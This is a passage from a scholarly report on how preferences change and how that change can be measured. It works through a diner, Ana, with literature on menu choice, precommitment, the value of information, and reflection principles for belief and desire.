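Their treatment of advertising comes closest to Ana's case. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates wants. Stigler and Becker reply that it changes how much of a commodity people believe they will get from a product, whether or not they are right, and so changes the commodity's shadow price. The talk on animal suffering would act as an advertisement against steak. Suppose the commodity Ana wants from dinner is an untroubled meal. A steak used to give her 10 units of this and now gives her none, while vegetables gave her 6 units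 before the talk and still do. She has always wanted more of it, so her taste has not changed. But these units are just the numbers from her table, relabeled. Unless we can measure how untroubled a meal is without looking at what she orders, the description will fit whatever she does.

### Whether the additions cost too much

Stigler and Becker say that economists who appeal to differences or changes in taste have offered only "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures". A critic can say the same about additions such as consumption capital. Freedman's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: George Stigler through Gary Becker's Eyes* (2016) reproduces a letter that the editor of the *American Economic Review* sent Stigler and Becker in April 1976, before their paper came out. The editor liked the paper, especially the section on advertising, but wrote that the sections on addiction, habits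 and fads did not seem to generate "any conceptually refutable hypotheses".

This criticism is a little harsh on the published version, which predicts, for example, that demand should respond little to price for a harmfully addictive commodity and strongly for a beneficially addictive one. It also explains how economists could estimate the response independently. An apparently harmful addiction with highly responsive demand would count against the theory.

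A critic in Mises Daily asks where the addict's unresponsive demand comes from, if not from a strong taste for euphoria, and why most people who try heroin never become addicted if they have the same tastes as those who do. Stigler and Becker could say that people start with different amounts of capital or face different costs, but they would need evidence. They admit they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

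A theorist who assumes that fundamental desires stay fixed, as they do in Bradley's model of Jeffrey conditioning, will be tempted to invent a relevant change of belief when they can't find one.

A defender of fixed preferences could describe the options in so much detail that the steak Ana wanted and the steak she rejected count as different outcomes, and then treat her change as learning which of the two she would get. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) accept that this strategy might work for some changes, but they see several obstacles to using it for all of them.

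- Learning can only move probability around among possibilities that Ana already took seriously. She could not have been unaware of any of them.
- Learning rules possibilities out for good, so it cannot easily explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences as her surroundings change.
- A person whose preferences changed only through learning would never need to bind herself. Yet a man fighting alcoholism may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that he would want wine once he was inside.

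Dietrich and List mainly object that the agent must now have beliefs and preferences about everything on the longer list. Suppose each of ten arguments about food might or might not persuade Ana. That gives 1,024 possible combinations, so a function that ranked two dishes in every state would have 2,048 entries. An observer could write these down, but if the function is supposed to be Ana's own, she must already have an attitude to eating steak after accepting the third, fifth and ninth arguments and rejecting the rest. This keeps the theory of her tastes simple by making the theory of her mind very complicated. A defender could reply that the entries only describe what she would choose, but that would make them predictions, like Fernando's about his retirement.

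The best argument for assuming stable tastes is that changes in taste can explain anything. If the price of steak rises and people buy more of it, we can say that they have come to like steak more, and if they buy much less, that they have come to like it less. Stigler and Becker say that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas an explanation by prices and incomes must be consistent with the rule that people consume less of a commodity as its shadow price rises.

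I think this is a good reason for economists to look hard for other explanations before they conclude that tastes changed. But an assumption can be useful in research even if it is false. Detectives may do well to assume that every death has a culprit until they have looked for one, although some people die by accident. Similarly, the usefulness of assuming fixed tastes across economics is very little evidence about whether Ana's values changed on a particular evening.

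### Letting different properties matter

Dietrich and List's own model allows preferences to change but restricts how. Options have properties, and at any time only some of these are "motivationally salient", meaning that they affect what the agent prefers. An underlying weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. The agent compares two options by applying this relation only to the salient properties of each.

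Suppose the only properties that ever matter to Ana are whether a dish is rich and whether it involves suffering. The steak has both and the vegetables have neither. Her weighing relation ranks "rich" first, then "neither", then "rich, with suffering", and "suffering" last.

| What is salient | How the steak counts | How the vegetables count | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness | Rich | Neither | Steak |
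| Suffering | Suffering | Neither | Vegetables |
| Both | Rich, with suffering | Neither | Vegetables |
| Nothing | Neither | Neither | Indifferent |

Before the talk only richness is salient, and afterwards both properties are. Ana may have known all along that cattle suffer, so she need not have learned anything. Dietrich and List give a similar example about cars. Drivers always knew that large SUVs burn a lot of fuel, but many switched to small cars once energy use started to matter to them. Fuel also became more expensive, but Dietrich and List presume that this doesn't explain the whole change.

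The model requires Ana to be indifferent between two dishes with the same salient properties. It also requires that her ranking of two dishes stay the same when a property that both lack becomes salient. If a talk about animal suffering reversed her ranking of two vegetable dishes that involve no such suffering, then the model or our list of properties would be wrong. Dietrich and List prove that preferences satisfying these two conditions always come from a single weighing relation, provided that whenever two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient on their own.

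The restriction is easy to measure in their version for cars and voters, which uses dimensions instead of yes-or-no properties. Ten dimensions give 1,024 possible sets of salient dimensions, and without any conditions the agent could have a separate utility function for each set. Under conditions similar to those above, ten simple functions are enough if at least three dimensions make a difference to her. Each function gives the value of one dimension, and she adds up the values of the salient dimensions.

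The model still needs a theory of which properties become salient and when. If our only evidence that suffering became salient is that Ana ordered vegetables, citing salience explains her order no better than saying that her taste changed. Dietrich and List leave the theory of salience to psychology, but they show that even weak assumptions would make the model testable. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, an agent can have at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference, so someone who strictly ranked nine dishes would refute that assumption.

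Dietrich and List also show how to rewrite their own model with fixed preferences. On this description, Ana chooses between dishes as she sees them. She always prefers a dish she sees only as rich to one she sees as neither rich nor involving suffering, and always prefers that one to a dish she sees as both. The talk changed how she sees the steak but not this ranking. Dietrich and List think the choice between the two descriptions is partly "in the eye of the beholder", although psychology may eventually favour one of them.

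### A function that includes the agent's own values

The rewriting becomes stranger if we treat U as something the agent should maximise and she has some control over her state. Let x be a number for how free her country is, with negative numbers for tyranny, and let c be a number for her values, which says how much she cares about freedom and in which direction. Define

U(c, x) = c × x

She wants x to be as high as possible if c is 2 and as low as possible if c is −2, so her values can reverse while U stays the same.

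Now suppose she lives under a tyranny that she cannot change, with x at −3, but can set c, which represents her values, anywhere between −2 and 2. U is −6 if she keeps c at 2, and 6 if she changes it to −2. So to maximise her supposedly fixed utility function, she should learn to love tyranny. Few people who care about freedom would see this as a way of getting what they want.

A defender could instead choose a function such as V(c, x) = c × x − 5|c|, which ranks the levels of freedom exactly as U does for every value of c. But when x is −3, V is highest at c = 0, where she doesn't care about freedom at all. We can't work out which function is hers from her preferences about freedom under each set of values, because those preferences give us no way to compare one set of values with another. We could also subtract a large amount for any departure from c = 2, and she would then keep her present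 values. But that function favors her present values, which is awkward for someone who says that her only real values are in the function as a whole.

Ana's table leads to equally odd advice. Suppose it is her own utility function, the talk can change her tastes, and she will stay unpersuaded if she skips it. Skipping it and having steak is worth 10 to her. Going is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, so she should stay away. If the talk instead informs her about cattle, as in the version where she starts out uncertain whether they suffer, the two rows and their probabilities are the same, but skipping the talk leaves her with a steak worth 7, so she should go.

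### Which future preferences should count

Spohn (2009), in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, argues that the usual models leave out something a person needs in order to decide. Economists tend to represent expected preference changes with a tree, which Spohn calls a global decision model. At each point where the agent might have to choose, the tree specifies her options, probabilities and utilities, which can differ from point to point. Spohn describes pairs of stories that share a tree but seem to call for different choices.

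One pair of stories is about beliefs. In the first, a patient has an even chance of having a disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he is ill and −2 if he is not, while going without is worth −10 if he is ill and 2 if he is not. A harmless test has an even chance of revealing whether he is ill and otherwise shows nothing, so he should take it. In the second, a traveller thinks his train leaves at either 8 or 11, and he considers both equally likely. He knows there is an even chance that he will forget one time overnight and become certain of the other. He can write both times down or trust his memory, and he should write them down. According to Spohn, the two stories have the same tree, with the same utilities and the same chances of ending up certain or unsure.

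I don't think this pair works, because the probabilities are enough to tell the two stories apart. Spohn's numbers imply that anyone who becomes certain is right. That is true of the test, but if it were true of the traveller's memory, forgetting would do him no harm. If he forgets a time at random, he will be wrong in half the cases where he becomes certain. Trusting his memory is then worth −1, compared with 0 for writing the times down, whereas taking the test is worth 1, compared with 0 for refusing it.

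Spohn's other pair of stories concerns preferences and avoids this problem. One evening he reads a brochure for a €3,000 holiday and wants to book it, but the agency is closed. He can commit himself to booking in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants to go. In the companion story, he is about to walk past street hawkers selling €20 trinkets he doesn't want. He can ignore them, or listen and risk letting them talk him into buying something. In both stories he now gives one option a utility of 1 and the other 0. He can preserve this ranking or give it an even chance of reversing.

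If we go by his present utilities, he gets 1 if he preserves the ranking and 0.5 on average if he does not, so he should commit to the holiday and ignore the hawkers. If we go by the utilities he will have when he chooses, he gets 1 either way, so it makes no difference what he does. No rule that uses only the tree, including these two, can distinguish the holiday from the trinkets. Yet it seems reasonable to sleep on the holiday but ignore the hawkers.

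Spohn thinks the missing information is whether the person judges the later situation to be better or worse for making the decision. He distrusts both his excitement over the brochure and the mood in which he would buy from a hawker. Somebody else might value her rare moments of excitement and book the holiday at once, and Spohn does not say that she would be wrong. He says he does not know how to build such judgements into a formal model. Adding detail to the tree could distinguish the two stories, but he expects that someone could then construct a new pair to fit the more detailed tree.

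The same problem arises for Ana. Imagine that the speaker is either a patient philosopher who answers all her questions or a showman who reduces his audience to tears. Each has a 0.3 chance of persuading her, and her utilities afterwards would be the same in either case. She might be happy to order after hearing the philosopher, but prefer to order her steak before hearing the showman. The same table of probabilities and utilities describes both evenings, so she has to decide for herself whether being persuaded would put her in a better position to choose her dinner.

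## Comparing choices made before and after the change

Suppose Ana has to book her table before the talk, and must choose between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that also serves vegetables. How much extra she would pay for the longer menu depends on what she expects to want after the talk and whether she wants her later self to get it. Her booking is better evidence than the order the waiter sees, because she makes it before the talk can persuade her.

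### Why anyone pays for a longer menu

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus, the sets of options from which they will choose later. Someone who knows exactly what she will want can rank menus by their best item. For her, combining two menus produces one only as good as the better of the two, because its best item was already on one of them. If Ana is certain she will want steak, a menu of steak and vegetables is worth as much to her as steak alone. If she instead strictly prefers the combined menu to each dish alone, she must be unsure what she will want.

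Kreps showed that under weak conditions, an agent who never minds having extra options ranks menus as if she used the formula

V(M) = Σₛ max U(x, s), where x ranges over the items on menu M

For each state s, she finds the best item on the menu, and then she adds up the utilities of these items. The theorist constructs the states and utilities from how she ranks menus beforehand, so her later choices can contradict them. By contrast, the function in the previous section fitted everyone because it listed whatever preferences a person went on to have.

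Unfortunately, many different sets of states can fit the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three options, which could be three dishes. The agent simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Either half of this table explains why:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
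| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Vegetables | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the A states, and 3, 5 and 6 with the B states. Both sets of states rank longer menus higher, but they imply very different tastes. In every A state she has one favourite dish and is indifferent between the other two, whereas in the B states she is never indifferent between any two.

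Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu has steak and a coin toss between vegetables and fish, and she can add a coin toss between steak and vegetables. If the A states are right, the menu is worth 5 to her with or without the addition. If the B states are right, the addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because in state B2 the new coin toss is worth 1.5 and everything else on the menu is worth only 1. Dekel and colleagues prove that her ranking of enough menus like these determines the set of later preferences she acts as if she expects, provided that each preference obeys expected utility theory.

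Dekel and colleagues wanted to model people who know that their view of the future is incomplete. Ana may have no idea what the speaker will say and still pay to have vegetables on the menu in case something puts her off steak. In the model, she replaces events she can't describe with preferences she might end up with. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether such a person really foresees those preferences or only behaves as if she did.

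### Planners who expect to break their plans

People also pay to have fewer options. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) considers a man who plans his spending over time and can revise the plan later. He gives less weight to pleasures further away. Suppose today's pleasures have weight 1, tomorrow's 0.6 and those of the day after 0.5. On Monday he weighs Tuesday against Wednesday at 0.6 to 0.5, or 1.2 to 1. On Tuesday the ratio is 1 to 0.6, or about 1.67 to 1, so he spends more that day than he planned, even though nothing unexpected has happened. He will keep to his plans in general only if the weights fall by the same proportion each day, as in 1, 0.6, 0.36.

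A man who doesn't notice this about himself keeps making plans and breaking them. Strotz called him a spendthrift, and later economists call him naive. A sophisticated planner knows what he will do. He can precommit, by removing the options he expects to misuse or attaching a penalty to them, or he can plan consistently, by choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz precommitted when he took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner.

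Strotz's explanation for why people don't precommit more often is that they are unsure about their future tastes and opportunities, and will pay to keep their options open. A person can therefore have one reason to add an item to a menu and another to remove it, and her payment shows only which reason is stronger.

### Four versions of Ana

The four diagnoses from the beginning of the report predict different bookings. Assume that one unit of utility is worth one pound to Ana in every state, and that each of the four versions of her has a 30% chance of being persuaded and will order vegetables if she is. This table gives the value each version places on the evening when she considers it in the afternoon.

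| | Talk, both dishes | Talk, steak only | No talk, both dishes | No talk, steak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-changer | 8.8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Endorser | 8.8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-endorser | 8.8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unforeseeing agent | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A steak is worth 7 to the belief-changer, who is unsure whether cattle suffer, if she skips the talk. If she hears the talk, she gets the 8.8 from the previous section when both dishes are available, and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 when there is only steak.

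The endorser accepts both rows of the original table as her own, so her figures with the talk are the same as the belief-changer's. Without the talk, her steak is worth 10.

In the afternoon, the non-endorser values steak at 10 and vegetables at 6, whatever happens later. The talk gives her a 0.3 chance of ordering vegetables, so by those values an evening with both dishes available is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If only steak is available, she will eat it, and the evening is worth 10.

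The unforeseeing agent expects to order steak and enjoy it, so she puts every evening at 10.

Subtracting one column from another gives the most each would pay. A negative number means that she would pay to avoid the thing.

| | To have vegetables on the menu, if she will hear the talk | To hear the talk, with both dishes available | To hear the talk, with steak alone available |
|---|---|---|---|
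| Belief-changer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Endorser | 1.8 | −1.2 | −3 |
| Non-endorser | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Unforeseeing agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a calculation from Ana's numbers and do not come from any of the works discussed here.

The price of the vegetables and the price of the talk with both dishes available together distinguish all four people. Both are needed, because the first is the same for the belief-changer and the endorser, and the second is the same for the endorser and the non-endorser. The last column is a check on the other two. Since nobody in the table would order vegetables without hearing the talk, the price of the talk with both dishes must equal its price with steak alone plus the price of the vegetables. For the endorser, a 0.3 probability of being persuaded out of a steak worth 10 is an expected loss of 3. Having vegetables on the menu gives her back 0.3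 × 6 = 1.8, so she is still 1.2 worse off than if she had stayed at home with a steak.

The non-endorser is a sophisticated planner in Strotz's sense. She would pay up to 1.2 to have the restaurant take vegetables off the menu, and if it refuses, she would pay up to 1.2 to miss the talk. Dekel and colleagues allow for people like her by letting some states count against a menu. Her value for a menu is

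V(M) = 3 + 0.7 × (best item if unpersuaded) − 0.2 × (best item if persuaded)

where the items have the utilities in Ana's original table. The formula gives 3 + 7 − 1.2 = 8.8 for both dishes and 3 + 7 − 0 = 10 for steak alone. The minus sign means that the better a menu would suit her once she is persuaded, the less she wants it now. This works because, with only two dishes, persuasion exactly reverses her ranking. Dekel and colleagues prove that when a formula of this additive kind fits an agent's ranking of menus with lotteries, the ranking also determines which states have a minus sign.

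The unforeseeing agent's three zeros fit equally well with her being an endorser or a non-endorser who failed to notice what she was like, so they don't support the claim, which a defender of fixed values will make, that she is really an endorser. If she had known about the 0.3 chance, she might have paid 1.8 to have the vegetables or 1.2 to get rid of them, and we can't tell which from what she did that afternoon. We could tell her about the risk and ask again. Her answer would show what she thinks once she knows, but the warning itself may have changed how she thinks about steak.

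### When information is worth having

An agent whose beliefs would change but whose values wouldn't would never pay to avoid the talk, because free information can't lower expected utility if it changes only what the agent believes. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had sketched another in an unpublished note.

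The proof compares two orders of calculation. If Ana decides before the talk, she averages the value of each dish over everything she might learn, and then picks the dish with the higher average:

max(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 6) = max(7, 6) = 7

If she decides afterwards, she picks the better dish in each case, and then the average is taken over her picks:

0.7 × max(10, 6) + 0.3 × max(0, 6) = 7 + 1.8 = 8.8

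Someone who decides later can always pick what she would have picked earlier, so the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. It is larger if anything she might learn would improve her choice. If steak is the only dish on the menu, she has nothing to choose, so both calculations give 7 and the talk is worth nothing to her.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends the theorem to people who change their minds just by thinking, so it can cover a talk that contains no new facts. The extension requires only that Ana now regards the coming change as learning. Her present confidence in something, supposing she will end up 90% confident of it, must then also be 90%. Under this kind of reflection principle, she trusts her later opinion, wherever it comes from.

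The theorem also assumes that getting the information doesn't change how good each option is. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the crime novel because she likes suspense. She would turn down even a free plot summary before choosing, because learning who the villain is would spoil the novel. The talk similarly makes the steak worse for the endorser, which is why she would give up 1.2 to miss it.

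If Ana would pay to avoid the talk, she expects it to do something other than give her useful information, but we can't tell from this alone whether to call that a change in values. The crime novel's reader would pay to avoid a plot summary, yet nobody would say that the summary changed her values, since she has liked suspense all along. A defender of stable tastes could say the same about Ana, who has perhaps always wanted an untroubled dinner.

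Skyrms points out another assumption, that the agent expects to reason well and to choose accordingly. His example of someone who doesn't is a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever his evidence shows. Ana may have a milder version of this worry. Suppose she thinks the speaker has a 0.3 chance of convincing her that cattle suffer, but that his success would be no evidence that they do. By her present opinion, steak is worth 7 whatever he says, but if convinced she would choose the vegetables, which are worth 6. Hearing him with both dishes available is therefore worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.7. She would pay 0.3 to avoid the talk or, if she had to attend, 0.3 to remove the vegetables. If steak were the only dish, the talk would make no difference to her. These prices have the same signs as the non-endorser's, although she distrusts only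 what she would come to believe about cattle.

A positive price is ambiguous too. Suppose persuasion left the value of steak at 10 but raised the value of vegetables from 6 to 16. An endorser would then value the talk with both dishes at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16 = 11.8. She would pay 1.8 for the vegetables, 1.8 for the talk with both dishes and nothing for the talk with steak alone, just as the belief-changer would. The second table distinguishes the endorser from the belief-changer only because persuasion makes dinner worse in Ana's case. If persuasion made dinner better, we would have to go back to asking for her conditional values.

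Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false even for changes of belief. They advise making what you do depend on the answer to a question, and hold that gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing this. The belief-changer passes their test because her order will depend on what she learns about cattle. In Schwarz's other counterexamples, someone has predicted the agent's behaviour and arranged the prizes to match, which seldom happens in a restaurant.

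### Comparing menus with later orders

The prices Ana pays in the afternoon show what she expects to choose, and her orders show what she actually chooses. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) works out when the two agree. It starts with an agent's ranking of menus and how often she later chooses each item. Here λ(x | M) is the frequency with which she chooses x from menu M, and M + x is the menu M with x added.

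They assume that her ranking of menus fits the formula

V(M) = Σₛ μ(s) × max Uₛ(x)

where μ(s) is the probability of state s and Uₛ gives her utilities in that state. They also assume that her later choices fit a matching pattern, in which some state occurs and she picks whatever is best in it, with some rule for breaking ties. If there are no ties, λ(x | M) is the total probability of the states in which x is the best item on M. Nothing so far requires the states behind her later choices to be the ones behind her ranking of menus. Two axioms connect them.

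- **Axiom 1.** If she strictly prefers M + x to M, then λ(x | M + x) > 0.
- **Axiom 2.** Suppose x is not on M, and λ(y | N + y) > 0 for every y close enough to x and every menu N close enough to M. Then she strictly prefers M + x to M.

Axiom 1 means she values an option only if she sometimes chooses it. Ahn and Sarver equate this with caring only about what she ends up choosing, so two menus are equally good to her if they lead to the same choices.

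Axiom 2 is roughly the converse, but the simple converse would be too strong. Suppose the menu has two identical plates of vegetables and she tosses a coin between them. She sometimes chooses the left-hand plate, yet she loses nothing if it is taken off the menu. The axiom rules out such ties by considering options close to the original. If we make the left-hand plate very slightly worse, say by adding a tiny chance of going hungry, she will never choose it again, which shows that she chose it before only to break a tie. If she really prefers a dish in some state, she will still choose it in that state after a small change like this.

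Ahn and Sarver show that both axioms hold exactly when a single list of states, with one set of probabilities and utilities, can produce both her ranking of menus and her later choices. To prove this, they take any finite collection of different rankings and construct a menu of lotteries on which each ranking has its own favourite. Removing a favourite makes the menu worse for her only if she expects to have the corresponding ranking, and she later chooses that favourite only if that ranking occurs. Axiom 1 therefore ensures that every ranking she expects does occur, and Axiom 2 ensures that she expects every ranking that occurs.

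In Ana's case, the belief-changer and the endorser satisfy both axioms, since they pay to add vegetables to the steak and order vegetables 30% of the time. The unforeseeing agent satisfies Axiom 1 because she never pays for anything she won't use. But she violates Axiom 2 because she pays nothing for vegetables and then orders them 30% of the time.

This pattern shows an overlooked state. Ahn and Sarver prove that Axiom 1 holds exactly when the states the agent expects are among those that occur. If Axiom 1 holds but Axiom 2 fails, at least one state that occurs is missing from her list. The unforeseeing agent's list contains only "unpersuaded", while her orders require both "unpersuaded" and "persuaded". Her orders also show how often the missing state occurs, but not how much is at stake in it. She prefers vegetables to steak when she is persuaded, but the utilities could be 6 and 0 or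 600 and 0, because she never chose a menu with that state in mind.

Conversely, if Ana paid 1.8 to have vegetables on the menu and then never ordered them, Axiom 1 would fail. She might have wrongly expected the talk to persuade her, or she might enjoy having a choice for its own sake.

The non-endorser does not fit the model, because Ahn and Sarver assume that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one, and she would pay 1.2 to make hers shorter. If we looked only at the two axioms, we might confuse her with the unforeseeing agent, since she too orders vegetables 30% of the time without having been willing to pay for them. We can tell them apart because she would pay to remove the vegetables, while the unforeseeing agent would pay nothing to keep or remove them. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) model people who are naive about temptation, which the earlier paper left out.

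A zero can also come from someone who foresaw the state. Ana might foresee persuasion and half endorse it, so that in the afternoon she values both dishes at 6 if it happens. She would then pay nothing to have vegetables on the menu, just like someone who had never thought of the possibility. But the talk would still lower the value of her evening from 10 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, with or without the vegetables. Asking her to put a price on the talk would therefore distinguish her from someone who had overlooked the possibility.

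### Separating chances from stakes

When Ana pays 1.8 to have vegetables on the menu, she may think that persuasion is fairly unlikely but would matter a lot, or that it is quite likely but would matter less. We can't infer which from her ranking of menus, because the formula uses only the product of a state's probability and its utilities. The two descriptions below give the same products, so they give every menu the same value.

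| | Chance | Steak | Vegetables | Chance × steak | Chance × vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, first description | 0.3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unpersuaded, first description | 0.7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4.2 |
| Persuaded, second description | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Unpersuaded, second description | 0.4 | 17.5 | 10.5 | 7 | 4.2 |

Adding lotteries to the menus doesn't help, since a lottery's utility in each state is an average of the numbers in that state's row. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, argues that earlier models of menu choice couldn't separate tastes from beliefs in general. He addresses this by letting the agent's choice of menu depend on outside information.

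Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane had already discussed this problem for ordinary bets in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), before these models were developed. Assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state doesn't solve it. If the exchange rate between dollars and yen depends on the state, a dollar prize and a yen prize can't both have a constant value, and the probabilities we attribute to the bettor will depend on which currency we treat as constant.

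Ahn and Sarver use Ana's later choices to decide which description to adopt. If she orders vegetables on 30% of evenings, they adopt the one that gives her a 0.3 chance of being persuaded, and if she orders them on 60%, the one that gives her a 0.6 chance. Fixing the probabilities also fixes the relative sizes of the utilities in different states. We can then say that persuaded Ana gains more from having vegetables instead of steak than unpersuaded Ana gains from the reverse.

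This solution assumes that she expects the frequencies that actually occur. Suppose she actually thinks persuasion has only a 0.1 chance and would make vegetables 6 better than steak, so she would pay 0.6 to have them on the menu. If she then orders them on 30% of evenings, she has underestimated the chance, but both axioms hold because she expects both states and both occur. In Ahn and Sarver's representation, she foresaw the 0.3 correctly, and vegetables are only 2 better than steak when she is persuaded, since 0.3 × 2 is also 0.6.

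The axioms can detect a state that a person overlooked completely, but not one whose probability she misjudged. This is a serious limitation if such misjudgments are common, as they were in an experiment on menu choice by the economist Le Yaouanq.

### What the test needs

To tell whether Ana misjudges the chance that the speaker will persuade her, we need a measure of utility that doesn't depend on the frequencies. Money could serve if a pound is worth the same to her whether or not he persuades her. We could then ask what she would pay for a ticket that returns £10 if he does. She would pay £1 if she thought the chance was 0.1, and £3 if she thought it was 0.3. But persuasion might also change what a pound is worth to her, for example by making her want to give to an animal charity. The price she would pay would then depend on both the chance and the change in the pound's value, and we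 couldn't separate the two.

The test also needs a record of choices made before the change, preferably choices with something at stake. If we ask Ana after dinner what she would have paid for the vegetables that afternoon, she may remember having doubts about steak all along, even if she had none. Her booking is more reliable evidence because later events can't change it.

Finally, the later choices have to be repeated, since a single order of vegetables could come from a diner with a 0.3 chance of ordering them or a 0.9 chance. Observing a hundred people once each is not a reliable substitute, because group averages can hide differences between people. Suppose 30 diners are certain that the talk will persuade them, 70 are certain that it won't, and all of them are right. The 30 would each pay 6 to have vegetables on the menu, and the 70 would pay nothing. The average payment is 1.8 and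 30% order vegetables, just as if all hundred had been unsure like Ana, each with a 0.3 chance of being persuaded. We would have to look at the individual payments to see that nobody was unsure.

Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, tested the model in an experiment on paid work. Subjects chose between menus of work contracts and later decided how much effort to put in under them. Of the subjects, 48% strictly preferred flexibility, and those willing to pay to include an option were more likely to use it. This is encouraging for the method, although a person's willingness to do a dull task may be much easier to predict than her response to a moral argument.

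Repetition creates a difficulty when the agent has overlooked a state. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge that she should learn about the state once it has occurred, so her ranking of menus may change. The Ana who lacks foresight books her first table without considering the vegetables. Once a speaker has put her off steak, she knows that it can happen, and afterwards she may book like one of the others.

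## Deciding what an expected change requires now

After one talk has put Ana off steak, she knows that another might. Suppose she puts the chance at 0.3 and has to order this afternoon for a dinner she will eat after the next talk. Should her forecast of how much she will value steak then change how much she values it now? Philosophers have studied the corresponding question about belief more thoroughly, and their answer applies only partly to desire.

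### Trusting one's later beliefs

Bas van Fraassen proposed his reflection principle in 1984. As before, p gives a person's probabilities now and q gives her probabilities at some later time. The principle requires that, for any proposition A and number x,

p(A | q(A) = x) = x

A person's probability for a claim A, on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree x, should be x. It follows that her present probability should be the average of the later probabilities she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. In Pettigrew's example, someone expects to be either 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, and thinks the two equally likely. She should be 65% confident today.

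The rule is plausible because a person who expects to find good evidence for something already has some evidence for it. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) imagines a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, although his procedures guarantee that his 8 a.m. forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. Listeners who have to plan in the evening want the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and he has not given them one. Van Fraassen draws from this case the weaker requirement that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to hold.

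*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the counterexamples to the original principle into six types. In an example of expected irrationality, someone knows that before tomorrow she will take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. She should not be 99% confident of that today. In an example of forgetting, a man eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal later but to remember that he has spaghetti one night in ten. He will later assign a probability of 0.1 to having eaten it tonight, but now he can see it on his plate.

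Briggs repairs the principle by limiting it to people who are certain that they will update by conditioning and that whatever they update on will be true. If such a person finds out that she will believe A to degree x, she finds out only that she will learn something she already takes to support A to degree x.

Few people are certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

p(A | q(A) = x) = x − D

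D is the amount by which a person expects x to exceed the probability that her evidence will support. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that if he tells her it landed heads, she will be certain of it. If he says heads, there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he has guessed correctly, so his report supports heads to degree 0.95. D is therefore 0.05, and she should now be 95% confident of heads on the supposition that she will become certain of it.

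Another of Briggs's examples is closer to Ana's. An agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university whose professors all hold that belief is partly a matter of choice, and she expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. The same forecast can require different responses now, depending on how she regards the change. If she regards it as a corruption of her standards, her later confidence gives her no reason to believe anything now. If she regards it as an education that would teach her to notice evidence she currently misses, she should defer to her later confidence. If she expects some of each, she can defer in part.

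Van Fraassen originally defended the principle by showing that anyone who breaks it will accept trades that lose money whatever happens. Suppose the woman who will take the drug is 1% confident today that she can fly. Today she will sell a ticket for 1 cent that pays a dollar if she can fly, and tomorrow, under the influence of the drug, she will buy it back for 99 cents. She loses 98 cents whether or not she can fly. Briggs replies that a sure loss sometimes reveals incoherence, as when someone's beliefs could not all be true together, but that here it reveals only what Briggs calls self-doubt. The woman's present beliefs are coherent, and they include a low opinion of the beliefs she will have tomorrow.

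### Two principles for desire

Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, distinguishes two ways of extending the principle to desire. With v for her desirabilities now and w for her desirabilities later, the conditional version is

v(A | w(A) = x) = x

and the averaging version is

v(A) = the expected value of w(A)

For belief, the averaging version follows from the conditional one. For desire it does not, and only the conditional version is a reasonable demand.

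Even the conditional version applies only if her desires will change in response to evidence, not because of something like a blow to the head. If Schwarz knew that tomorrow he would learn something that made him desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend, he should already want to go. He sketches a proof that, under this restriction, reflection for belief implies conditional reflection for desire.

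1. Suppose that she will desire A to degree x, and that this will be her rational response to whatever she learns.
2. List everything she might learn, and pick out the items that would make her desire A to degree x. Let E be the proposition that one of these items is true.
3. On the supposition in step 1, she is certain that she will come to be certain of E. By reflection for belief, she should be certain of E now.
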